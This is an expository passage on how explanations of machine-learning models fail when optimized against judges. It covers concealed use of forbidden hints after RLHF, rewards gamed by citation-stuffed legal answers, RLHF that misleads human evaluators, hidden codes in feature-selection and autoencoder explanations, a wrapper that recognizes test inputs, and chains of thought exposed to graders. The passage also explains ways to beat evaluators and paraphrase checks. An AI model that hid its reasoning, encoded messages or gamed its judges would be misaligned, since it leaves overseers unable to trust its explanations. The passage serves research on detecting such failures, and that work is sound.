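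Every usable explanation leaves something out. An omission is a fault only if the missing detail would change the reader's predictions in cases that matter. Suppose a hospital model flags patients for a doctor when the average of three temperature readings exceeds 38.1 °C, but never flags anyone whose blood test is missing. A short explanation is that the model flags patients with a temperature above 38 °C. Among 1,000 patients, a reader might make 20 wrong predictions because the explanation simplifies the temperature rule and another 20 because it omits the blood test condition.

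Rounding the threshold and leaving out the blood test each lower fidelity by two percentage points, but only leaving out the blood test is misleading. Rounding is harmless because the 20 patients it affects are borderline cases. Leaving out the blood test affects 20 others, who may have high fevers, and a nurse who relies on the explanation would be reassured by the absence of a flag. Adding "unless the blood test is missing" would have taken only six more words.

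The data may not include the cases that matter. The explanations "it goes for the coin" and "it runs right" predict the same behaviour on every level where the coin is at the right-hand end, and differ only when the coin is elsewhere. Someone who knows how people will use the model therefore has to choose the test cases.

### Giving the judge evidence of what caused the answer

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested a judge with and without evidence of what caused a model's answers. The train problem comes from their "Math Book" task, in which Llama-3.1-8B had to solve 254 multiple-choice algebra problems. Each prompt contained the solution and an instruction not to use it. In the "BiasQA" task, the model chose a male or female pronoun for each of 315 sentences that mentioned an occupation, and was told not to rely on stereotypes.

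The researchers tested whether the model used the forbidden information by removing that information and asking again. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't acknowledge using the information and the answer was correct (or stereotypical) only when the information was present.

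Two off-the-shelf reward models, with 27 billion and 8 billion parameters, served as judges. On a sample of 200 algebra problems, with the instruction, the larger judge gave correct responses lower scores if they admitted using the solutions. Without the instruction, correct responses scored highly whether they admitted it or not. Because the judge could not detect whether a response had used the solutions, it could penalize that use only when the response admitted it.

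Even before optimization, the model solved 74.8% of the algebra problems with the solution in the prompt and 56.7% without it, but acknowledged using the solution in only 1.6% of responses. Ferreira and colleagues then had a judge rank ten responses to each training prompt and trained the model to prefer the best to the worst. After training with the larger judge, accuracy was 81.6% with the solution and 57.7% without it. The gap grew from 18.1 to 23.9 percentage points, while the acknowledgement rate rose only to 4.3%.

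Picking the best of 16 responses gave less clear evidence of growing concealment in algebra. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, but the gap between accuracy with and without the solution narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so the selected answers did not depend more on the solution overall. With pronouns, the corresponding gap in stereotypical answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgements increased by only seven.

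Ferreira and colleagues then gave the judge evidence about what caused the model's answer. If removing the information changed the answer, they added a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the response before the judge scored it. A stricter version added the sentence only if the original answer was correct or stereotypical and the new answer was not. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations when the model always chose its most likely next word.

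| Training | Algebra, larger judge | Pronouns, larger judge | Algebra, smaller judge | Pronouns, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 13.7 | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Judge sees only the text | 27.2 | 20.8 | 25.7 | 13.2 |
| Sentence added after any change | 28.3 | 10.7 | 24.5 | 8.0 |
| Sentence added under the stricter rule | 23.6 | 12.3 | 22.8 | 7.4 |

The evidence helped much more with pronouns than with algebra. When the researchers took a majority vote over 16 sampled responses, the larger judge raised the unfaithful share for pronouns from 14.1% to 25.0%, and the added sentences lowered it to between 7.5% and 11.7%. Across both ways of choosing an answer, training with a text-only judge raised the unfaithful share in six of eight comparisons. The exceptions were the two for pronouns with the smaller judge. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect in the best-of-16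 test, so the benefit came from the evidence and not just from the wording.

Under the stricter rule with the larger judge, the algebra gap fell back to 18.6 points, but acknowledgements also fell, from 4.3% to 2.9%, so the improvement doesn't mean that the model became more candid. This is probably because the researchers added the sentence whether or not the explanation already contained an acknowledgement, so including one brought no advantage. A response could avoid the penalty only if its answer did not depend on the forbidden information. The method therefore made some explanations true by changing how the model reached its answers.

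It also requires the developer to know which information to remove. Nobody would have prepared a comparison for an unexpected cause, such as the agent's habit of running right. The judge's evidence also came from a single sampled answer to the changed prompt, so some answers will have differed by chance.

### Legal arguments without an answer

A reward can also select explanations that lead to no answer. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness. On 320 test questions, the average response grew from 107 to 193 words, while the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Because a missing answer counted as wrong, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

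The length limit may have cut off many of the model's answers, so the model may not have learned to avoid committing itself. Responses could have at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged 250 in the second half of training, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility and say that a test with a higher limit would settle the question.

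They also present a proof that never answering is optimal under such a reward. But the proof assumes that a model can write equally long and lawyerly text with or without an answer. If so, adding "Answer: Yes" to a finished response would not lower the reward, and the two extra words would count towards length. The reward gives the model no reason to answer, but answering lowers it only when space runs out.

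It is also unclear whether the model kept its legal judgement. Among the roughly 35 test questions that it still answered, it got 65.7% right, up from 55.6% before training. On a smaller set of 84 questions from the training run, its accuracy fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the 20.0% is one correct answer out of five.

On those 84 questions, the trained model's responses contained 12 case names. All of them passed an automated plausibility check, which only required each party's name to have at least three letters. *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times, which suggests the model had memorized the phrase. Some of the other names may refer to real cases. Counting citations rewards responses that appear to give legal reasons, without checking that the cases exist or support the argument.

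A simplicity judge would score shorter responses higher, but it can do so regardless of their content. Before training, the model answered one question with just "Answer: Yes". Judged by word count, this would be almost perfect, though it contains no reasons.

### A judge that never saw the story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimized arguments mislead people, and not only automated judges. They trained a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a judge that imitates people's preferences. The model answered questions about stories roughly 5,000 tokens long and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to check each answer. With a judge based on general human preferences, training raised the evaluators' approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed the model's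 accuracy. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a programming task with ten evaluators, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. During training, the judge received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The model received only a short opening passage of the story, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of these passages lacked the information needed to answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its arguments sound convincing.

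Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and enough context for both the model and the judge. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the judge, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the judge's score rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the three original setups and did not repeat the tests with people.

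The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers, but the size of that effect is weak evidence about RLHF under normal conditions. The flaw still usefully illustrates what a judge can't reward. Without the story, the judge couldn't reward correctness. Supplying the story solves that problem because the story determines the right answer. No additional document would show why a model gave its answer, since that evidence has to come from the model itself.

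Other work suggests that training for approval can encourage omission without falsehood. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to over 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with selected true statements). A fact-checker that examined each sentence separately could miss paltering because each sentence is true.

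### Training on measured internal facts

Li and colleagues measured the model instead of judging plausibility. Besides labels for internal features, they used the results of two kinds of intervention. In one, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the output changed, for instance from France to Italy. In the other, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and recorded how the answer changed when they removed the hint.

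They then trained a language model, the explainer, to state the recorded results, and tested it on new cases. The table shows how often its statement matched the measurement on both whether the output changed and what it became. The model under study was always the original Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Replaced internal activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
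| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

This scoring avoids the problem with text-only judges. If two models give the same answer and the same explanation, but only one relied on the hint, removing the hint will usually show which one did. An explanation that names the wrong cause then scores zero, even if it is fluent.

Another language model judged the explainer's feature descriptions by comparing them with automatically generated labels, which were a weaker standard. When Li and colleagues instead tested how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity, the trained explainer scored 45.1 out of 100 and the labels 43.3, so errors in the labels limited what a comparison with them could show. The advantage of self-description also extended to a closely related model, Llama-3-8B, which described the features of Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The larger Llama-3.1-70B did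 worse on several measures, probably because its internal activity was less similar.

The explainer's output describes the result of an intervention that a researcher chose, and it can be right about the hint while leaving out every other influence on the answer. The experiments don't test whether the same model would give more faithful explanations in ordinary conversation, or whether people would understand them. Beyond the short answer format, they also don't push the explainer to be brief, so they don't show whether its self-reports would stay accurate if they were also scored for simplicity. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases, users must check such reports against more rigorous methods.

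### Whether graders see a model's reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. If the grader sees this text during training, optimization can change the text to get a higher score. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a monitor read the reasoning throughout training and models learned to write reasoning that misled it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct incentive to write misleading reasoning.

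Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on its Claude Mythos model that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer training episodes for Opus 4.6. Exposure doesn't prove that the reasoning became less faithful, because that depends on whether the reward responded to the content of the reasoning.

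OpenAI has released tests of how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, and has added results to the safety documentation for GPT-5.4 thinking and several earlier models. These tests can show that the reasoning has become less useful to monitors, but a good result doesn't prove that graders never saw it. Even when the reasoning is hidden from graders, they usually still read the final response, so the model is still under pressure to write explanations there that they rate highly.

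## Explanations that carry information human readers miss

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, describe a program that explains a film-review classifier by showing one token (a word or punctuation mark) from each review. It shows a full stop when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. The explanation is about as short as possible, and a second program that has learned this convention can recover every prediction from it, but a person who sees a full stop learns nothing about the film or the classifier.

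This is encoding, in which the choice or form of the explanation conveys the answer but the evidence it states does not. Researchers could read the answers to test questions that the regression models printed, but a reader who doesn't know the convention wouldn't recognize a full stop as an answer.

### How training produces a code

Nobody has to design such a convention. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that it can arise from a popular way of training explanations with two neural networks. A selector receives the whole input and picks the parts to show. A predictor receives only those parts, with a mask over everything else, and predicts the label. Training adjusts both networks together to raise the average of

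log p(correct label | parts shown) − λ × number of parts shown

where λ sets how much brevity counts. The second term is a simplicity score of the counting kind.

The predictor receives the positions of the gaps as well as the visible parts, which makes a code possible. Suppose that early in training the selector happens to show the full stop slightly more often in positive reviews. The predictor learns this association and leans towards "positive" when it receives a full stop. The selector can then raise the score by showing the full stop more consistently in positive reviews. This strengthens the association, and the cycle can continue until the code is reliable.

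Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts as there are classes, the highest-scoring solution shows at most one part per case. This is because the brevity term subtracts 5λ from the score of an honest explanation that needs five words, but only λ from the score of a one-word code that predicts equally well. When the label is uncertain, different selections can stand for different probabilities, so a code can also convey "70% positive".

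The existing method L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy when limited to a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the full image. One pixel's brightness reveals very little about a digit, but the pixel's position can identify it, because a 28 × 28 image has 784 positions and only ten are needed, one for each digit.

Another code leaves out the input that determines which other inputs matter. Troponin, for example, is a blood measure of heart injury. If it is abnormal in a patient with chest pain, a heart scan helps predict the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector that shows only the scan or the X-ray still passes on the troponin result through its choice of picture. A doctor who reads the explanation sees a relevant picture and has no reason to suspect that a blood test determined which one. On three artificial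 data sets with an input like troponin, three jointly trained methods showed that input in 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in all of them.

### An evaluator trained on random selections

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, EVAL-X, is a separate evaluator that never trains on the selector's choices. For each training example, a coin flip decides whether to hide each part of the input, and the evaluator learns to predict the label from what remains. Because the coin flips have nothing to do with the label, the evaluator can't learn from the pattern of gaps, only from the visible values. Its weights then stay fixed while it predicts labels from the selector's explanations. If its accuracy is much lower than the original predictor's, the explanations probably contain a code. Training a new predictor on the selector's output would not help, because it could learn the code again.

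The full stop fails this test, since both positive and negative reviews contain full stops. The table shows the results for handwritten digits. Jethani and colleagues use BASE-X, a jointly trained method, as a control for their own explanation method, REAL-X.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
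| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so the pixels L2X selected were almost worthless as evidence. REAL-X trains its own predictor on random selections as well, so it optimizes against a near copy of the judge, and its 86.7% is not an independent result.

A comparison with people is more reassuring. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X came first with an average rank of 1.08. EVAL-X was less informative about the other three methods. Among them, it gave L2X the highest accuracy (54.0%) and BASE-X the lowest (51.7%), while the radiologists ranked BASE-X highest and L2X last. Those accuracies are barely distinguishable from guessing or from each other, given 300 test images and two roughly equally common diagnoses.

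### Words chosen to suit the evaluator

Hsia and colleagues then optimized explanations against EVAL-X, using film reviews and a classifier with 92.5% accuracy. From the training reviews, they calculated how much more often each token occurred under one label than under the other. For each new review, they selected the tokens that most strongly favoured the label the classifier predicted. They used no other information about the classifier. The table gives EVAL-X's accuracy on these selections, averaged over five training runs of the evaluator.

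| Tokens shown | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10% as detection. By that threshold, EVAL-X no longer detected the code at ten tokens, and there was almost no drop at 100 tokens.

Suppose a review reads "The cast is superb but the plot is tedious". The method shows "superb" if the classifier predicts "positive" and "tedious" if it predicts "negative". In both cases, EVAL-X would probably predict the same label from the word shown, and so would many people. Either word, unlike a full stop, has some bearing on the film. But the review contains an equally convincing word for the opposite prediction, and the selection doesn't show how the classifier weighed the two.

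A good EVAL-X score can't show that an explanation is free of encoding, which was the purpose of the test. EVAL-X tests whether the visible words support the label and was not built to test how a particular classifier reached it. It is therefore arguably right to accept "superb", which is real evidence of a positive review.

A method with access to the evaluator can get the desired label from EVAL-X by showing a single token. It tries the tokens one at a time and shows any token for which EVAL-X gives that label. If each of 100 tokens in a long review independently had a 5% chance of producing the label, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If every review contains such a token, EVAL-X's accuracy equals the classifier's.

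Keeping the evaluator's weights secret gives limited protection. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of the evaluator with the same recipe and selected tokens by majority vote among them. The real evaluator then reached 84.0% with one token, 80.0% with ten, and 91.0% with 100. The copies were easy to make because the recipe is simple and the evaluator learns from the classifier's own training data.

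### A classifier that recognizes the test

In a separate experiment, Hsia and colleagues left the explanations alone and changed the classifier's behaviour under test. They wanted to raise comprehensiveness, a score meant to show whether an explanation includes everything that mattered:

confidence on the full review − confidence after removing the explanation

Both terms refer to the label that the classifier originally predicted. If its confidence is 0.7 on the full review and 0.4 on the rest, comprehensiveness is 0.3. It could be at most 0.7, if confidence on the rest were zero. Long reviews tend to score low because removing a tenth of the tokens leaves many other clues. On the film reviews, the classifier's confidence after the removal still averaged 77.7%.

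A review with its most important words missing doesn't look like a normal review. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish complete reviews, explanations alone, and reviews without their explanations, and wrapped it around the classifier. The wrapper returned the classifier's normal output for complete reviews, but set the confidence in the original label to zero when the detector recognized a review with its explanation removed.

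The wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. The classifier's task score stayed at 92.4, and its predictions and explanations for normal reviews did not change. The detector was right 93.3% of the time. Even for randomly highlighted words, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.01 to 0.65. LIME, the best of the tested explanation methods without the wrapper, scored 0.38.

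This exploits a gap similar to the one encoding exploits, because the form of the test input carries a signal unrelated to the quality of the explanation. It isn't encoding in the strict sense, since no message passes through the explanation. A developer would have to build such a wrapper on purpose, so the result shows that the score can be exploited this way, not how often it happens. Anyone who uses comprehensiveness to compare classifiers from competing developers has reason to worry about it.

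### A statistical definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, respond to these problems with a general definition. Let v be the positions an explanation shows, x<sub>v</sub> the values at those positions, and y the label. Let E<sub>v</sub> equal 1 if the selector chose exactly these positions. The explanation encodes if

p(y | x<sub>v</sub>, E<sub>v</sub> = 1) ≠ p(y | x<sub>v</sub>)

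for more than a negligible share of cases. In words, the fact that the selector chose these inputs reveals something about the label that the inputs themselves do not.

Suppose that half of all reviews receive a positive prediction, that every review contains a full stop, and that the selector shows the full stop only when the prediction is positive. Knowing that a review contains a full stop leaves the probability of a positive prediction at 50%, but knowing that the selector showed it raises the probability to 100%. The definition also covers the word lists. Suppose 80% of reviews containing "superb" receive a positive prediction. If the selector shows the word only after a positive prediction, knowing that it was shown raises the probability from 80% to 100%.

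An explanation can avoid encoding and still explain very little. For example, a selector that always shows the first word of a review never encodes, because a choice that is the same for every review conveys no information.

Puli and colleagues use the definition to evaluate the tests. A weak detector gives its highest score only to explanations that don't encode. A strong detector ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one, using an example with three fair coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c = 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c = 0. The flip c corresponds to the troponin result.

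The EVAL-X score here is the average log probability of the correct label, so values closer to zero are better. An exact evaluator that receives only a assigns a probability of 0.7 to y = a, the average of 0.9 (when c = 1) and 0.5 (when c = 0). If the selector shows a only when c = 1, the label actually equals a in 90% of those cases, so the score is 0.9 log 0.7 + 0.1 log 0.3 = −0.44. The other scores are calculated the same way.

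| Explanation | Inputs shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X score | Score with a penalty for encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b it points to | 2 | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| a if c = 1, otherwise b | 1 | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | 1 | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | 1 | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A simplicity requirement can change which explanation scores best on EVAL-X. The honest explanation, which shows two inputs, scores best when there is no limit on length, but the encoding explanation scores best when only one input may be shown.

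REAL-X did the same. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one input, it left out the deciding input in at least 80% of simulated cases. They also tested it on pictures that combined coloured patches with photographs of cats and dogs, where the colour determined which animal gave the label. REAL-X showed the right animal and omitted the colour every time.

### Detecting or preventing a code

The penalized scores in the table come from STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues' own test. It subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score, equal to α times the information that the selector's choice adds about the label beyond the visible values. That added information, a conditional mutual information, is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. In the coin example, it is about 0.10 for the encoding explanation, so any α above roughly 2.5 ranks that explanation last. The table uses α = 20, the value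 from their experiments. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, STRIPE-X always ranks a non-encoding explanation above an encoding one.

Their proof that EVAL-X is a weak detector need not conflict with the near-perfect accuracy that Hsia and colleagues obtained from encoded explanations. The proof concerns log probabilities from an exact evaluator, whereas Hsia and colleagues measured the accuracy of a trained one. For accuracy, a token that moves the evaluator from 50% to 51% counts as much as one that moves it to 99%. A search can also look for the trained evaluator's mistakes, which an exact evaluator wouldn't make.

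STRIPE-X also depends on two trained models, one that estimates the label from any subset of the inputs and another that estimates which inputs the selector will choose. Puli and colleagues warn that with a large α, errors in these estimates can give a non-encoding explanation a bad score, while with a small α, some encoding explanations can score well. They also suggest optimizing explanations against STRIPE-X in future work, which would expose its estimates to the kind of search that defeated EVAL-X.

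Encoding doesn't require training against a judge. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to classify short reviews and select the important words. Each review used one adjective for a day and another for a film, and ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the adjectives. The prompt told the model to include every word it had based its selection on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending, which determined whether the adjectives were swapped. For one review it picked "hollow", and when the ending changed, it picked "resplendent". Llama 3's STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69, the threshold for encoding in this task.

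This fits the definition because the reader can't tell why the explanation changed from "hollow" to "resplendent". Most people would call it an omission rather than a code, and nothing suggests an intent to hide anything, but the definition doesn't depend on intent.

Another approach is to make encoding impossible. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) have the selector reveal inputs step by step. It bases each choice only on values it has already revealed, and it can't hide them again. They prove that such a selection carries no extra information about the label or the hidden inputs, because the selector never had access to anything it didn't show. In the chest-pain example, the selector would have to reveal the troponin result before using it to choose a picture.

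This makes some explanations longer, since the deciding input now counts towards the length. The selector must also make its first choice before seeing any of the input, so for a film review it would have to pick a position without having read a word. This seems a poor way to explain free-flowing text, but a sensible way to explain a table of medical tests.

### Descriptions of a model's internal activity

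The studies above concern explanations that select inputs. Free text offers many more places for a code, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for one in a method that Anthropic published in May 2026. The method describes activations, the long lists of numbers that represent a language model's internal state at a given point in a text. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description of at most a few hundred words. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. The score is

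1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

so a perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always producing the average activation scores 0.

The score contains no term for truth or readability. Suppose the verbalizer writes "volcanoes" for every activation about Korean history and "Korean history" for every activation about volcanoes. If the reconstructor reverses the swap, its output and the score are the same as they would be with the true descriptions. The same holds for any one-to-one exchange of descriptions that the reconstructor reverses.

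The convention the two models adopt therefore depends largely on where training starts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave a reconstruction score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the verbalizer by reinforcement learning to improve the reconstruction, with a penalty on KL divergence, while the reconstructor learned from the verbalizer's new descriptions. The score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the score rose.

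To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the finished descriptions and ran the reconstructor again. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially. The researchers don't consider this clear evidence of a code, because both changes also delete content.

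Editing the content of a description gave some evidence that the reconstructor uses words in their ordinary sense. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a hungry animal, and the description of its activation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, replaced related words such as "carrots", and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activation. The edit worked about half the time, most often producing a line that ended in "mouse" or "house". It would be unlikely to have had this effect if "rabbit" had been an arbitrary code word for something else.

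Many details in the descriptions were false. The verbalizer invented quotations and named sources that did not appear in the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough optimization pressure would probably produce hidden codes eventually, though they have not seen this in their runs.

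### Starting from implausible descriptions

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests the effect of the starting point in Qwen2.5-7B by altering the summaries that Claude supplies before reinforcement learning. The resulting systems were somewhat robust to irrelevant statements and to a prevailing sentiment in the summaries. But when a system started from entirely implausible statements, 99.3% of its own statements were implausible, and it still reconstructed activations nearly as well as the systems that started from plausible statements.

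This is close to the volcano example. The reconstructor needs descriptions that differ consistently between activations, and implausible statements can do that about as well as plausible ones. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a smaller test, supports this. On a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, training raised the reconstruction score from 0.185 to 0.413, but about 90% of the specific claims, such as names and numbers, had no support in the input. Language-model judges preferred the post-training descriptions only 54.5% of the time, with an interval of 45.2% to 63.5%, so there may have been no improvement to detect.

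These results show a weakness of the reconstruction score, but they don't isolate the effect of optimizing against a fixed judge, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together. The reconstructor is fixed within a single training step, but it then learns from the verbalizer's latest descriptions and can adopt any convention they contain. Jethani and colleagues' selector and predictor developed their codes in the same way.

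Freezing the reconstructor after it had learned from accurate summaries would prevent it and the verbalizer from developing a new shared code, which they can do when trained together. If the verbalizer suddenly wrote "volcanoes" for Korean history, it would score badly because the reconstructor would return the wrong activation. But the verbalizer could still exploit the reconstructor's existing errors by finding odd phrases that happen to produce a good reconstruction, much as Hsia and colleagues searched for tokens that suited EVAL-X.

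### What paraphrasing can reveal

A paraphrase test rewords an explanation without changing its meaning and checks whether the program that uses it still performs as well. A sharp drop in performance suggests that the program relied on the wording. The test can expose information encoded in punctuation, word choice between synonyms, or sentence order.

Rewording or reordering an explanation can't expose a code that depends on meaning. Five bullet points can appear in 120 different orders, so their order can convey log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, and shuffling them destroys the message. But there are also 120 ways to choose three facts from a list of ten, so the choice of facts can convey the same 6.9 bits. Paraphrasing the explanation, reordering it or translating it into French would preserve this message, because the three facts would stay the same. For example, explanations could mention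 the acting whenever the prediction is positive and the music whenever it is negative, even if every statement is true.

The small losses that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured are therefore good evidence against a code that depends heavily on exact wording or order, but not against a swap like the one between volcanoes and Korean history, since the French "volcans" would carry the code as well as "volcanoes" does. A large loss can also be hard to interpret, because a rewrite that drops a detail lowers the score even when there is no code.

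Checking the claims against the original text would catch the volcano swap, but not a code based on which true facts are chosen. Detecting that code would require testing whether the choice predicts the label better than the facts alone do. This test applies Puli and colleagues' definition to prose. They note that written rationales can encode predictions too, but leave tests for such text to future work. A language model's written reasoning before its answer could likewise convey information to another model without a human reader noticing.

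## Whether hidden tests, other judges and people detect the failure

A paraphrase test checks for messages hidden in the wording. Held-out questions catch memorized answers, as they did in *Agentic-imodels*, and take little work beyond writing them.

A held-out test can't detect a weakness that all the questions share. More questions of the same kinds would have made the scores in *Agentic-imodels* more precise without exposing the false "Ridge Regression" headings.

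A held-out test also becomes less reliable when a developer uses it repeatedly to choose between explanations. Suppose a developer has 100 equally good explanations, each of which lets the judge answer 70% of all possible questions, and chance decides which questions it fails. On a test of 157 questions, the scores then have a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, and the best of the 100 averages about 79%. A developer who picks the explanation with the highest score therefore overestimates it by about nine points, even if nobody has read the questions. Testing that explanation once on a second hidden set would bring the estimate back to about 70%.

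Developers can know how a test is scored even when its questions are secret. Schuff and colleagues studied a public ranking of systems that answer questions and name the sentences supporting each answer. The test questions were secret, but developers knew that the ranking rewarded overlap with human-annotated answers and sentences. The rank correlation between this score and users' ratings, computed over a sliding 12-month window, fell over time from moderately positive to low and even negative. The study included only ten real systems, each rated by five people, so every window contained few systems and the trend is suggestive at best.

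### Stopping early and limiting drift

A developer can also stop the search early or penalize KL divergence from the original system. Neither method needs another judge, but both prevent real improvements along with false ones.

A limit on drift gives less protection against loopholes that were common at the start. If the original system used a loophole with probability p, a system that always uses it has a KL divergence from the original of at least log(1/p). That is 6.9 for a loophole that occurred once in 1,000 outputs and 2.3 for one that occurred once in ten. A limit of 3 would therefore allow constant use of the common loophole. It would prevent constant use of the rare one, though the system could still use it about half the time.

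A limit strict enough to prevent overoptimization can also lower quality. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained language models against a single reward model and needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, but that penalty noticeably lowered the final quality. Limiting the number of edited words in a prompt is an even rougher control because, as Wahi points out, one added line can change behaviour a great deal, while a long addition can hardly change it.

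The developer can't determine from either method when to stop optimizing. People could test explanations saved at several stages, but the first decline in quality may not be the right point to stop. Wahi cites a theoretical analysis in which, under some conditions, true quality falls and then improves.

### Averaging several judges

A developer can also score each explanation with several judges and average the results, which multiplies the cost of scoring by the number of judges. Suppose each of k judges has error variance s² and any two judges' errors have correlation r, which is zero or positive. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance rs² and an individual part with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by k, so the average has error variance

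s² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

With s² = 1 and r = 0.6, averaging five judges still leaves an error variance of 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.6. The table applies this to the earlier example of normally distributed quality and errors, where a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 explanations. T is again the reader's understanding.

| Judges | Error variance, r = 0 | Expected T, r = 0 | Error variance, r = 0.6 | Expected T, r = 0.6 |
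|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2.29 | 0.68 | 1.93 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 2.46 | 0.62 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.51 | 0.60 | 1.98 |

Searching through more candidates can cancel the benefit of averaging several judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the winner of K candidates has an average score at most √(2v log K) above its true quality. Here v is the error variance of the averaged score, and the errors must have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For 100 candidates, the limit is 3.03 with one judge and 2.50 with the five correlated judges. With the five judges, the limit returns to 3.03 at about 870 candidates.

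### What agreement between judges can't show

If two judges give similar scores, they may both be detecting real differences in quality, or they may share their errors. If true quality has variance 4 and each judge's errors have variance 1 and are independent of the other's, the scores have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.8. If true quality and each judge's errors all have variance 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the scores have a correlation of 1.6/2, which is also 0.8. The correlation of 0.83 between GPT-4o's and GPT-5.4's scores for regression models is compatible with either case.

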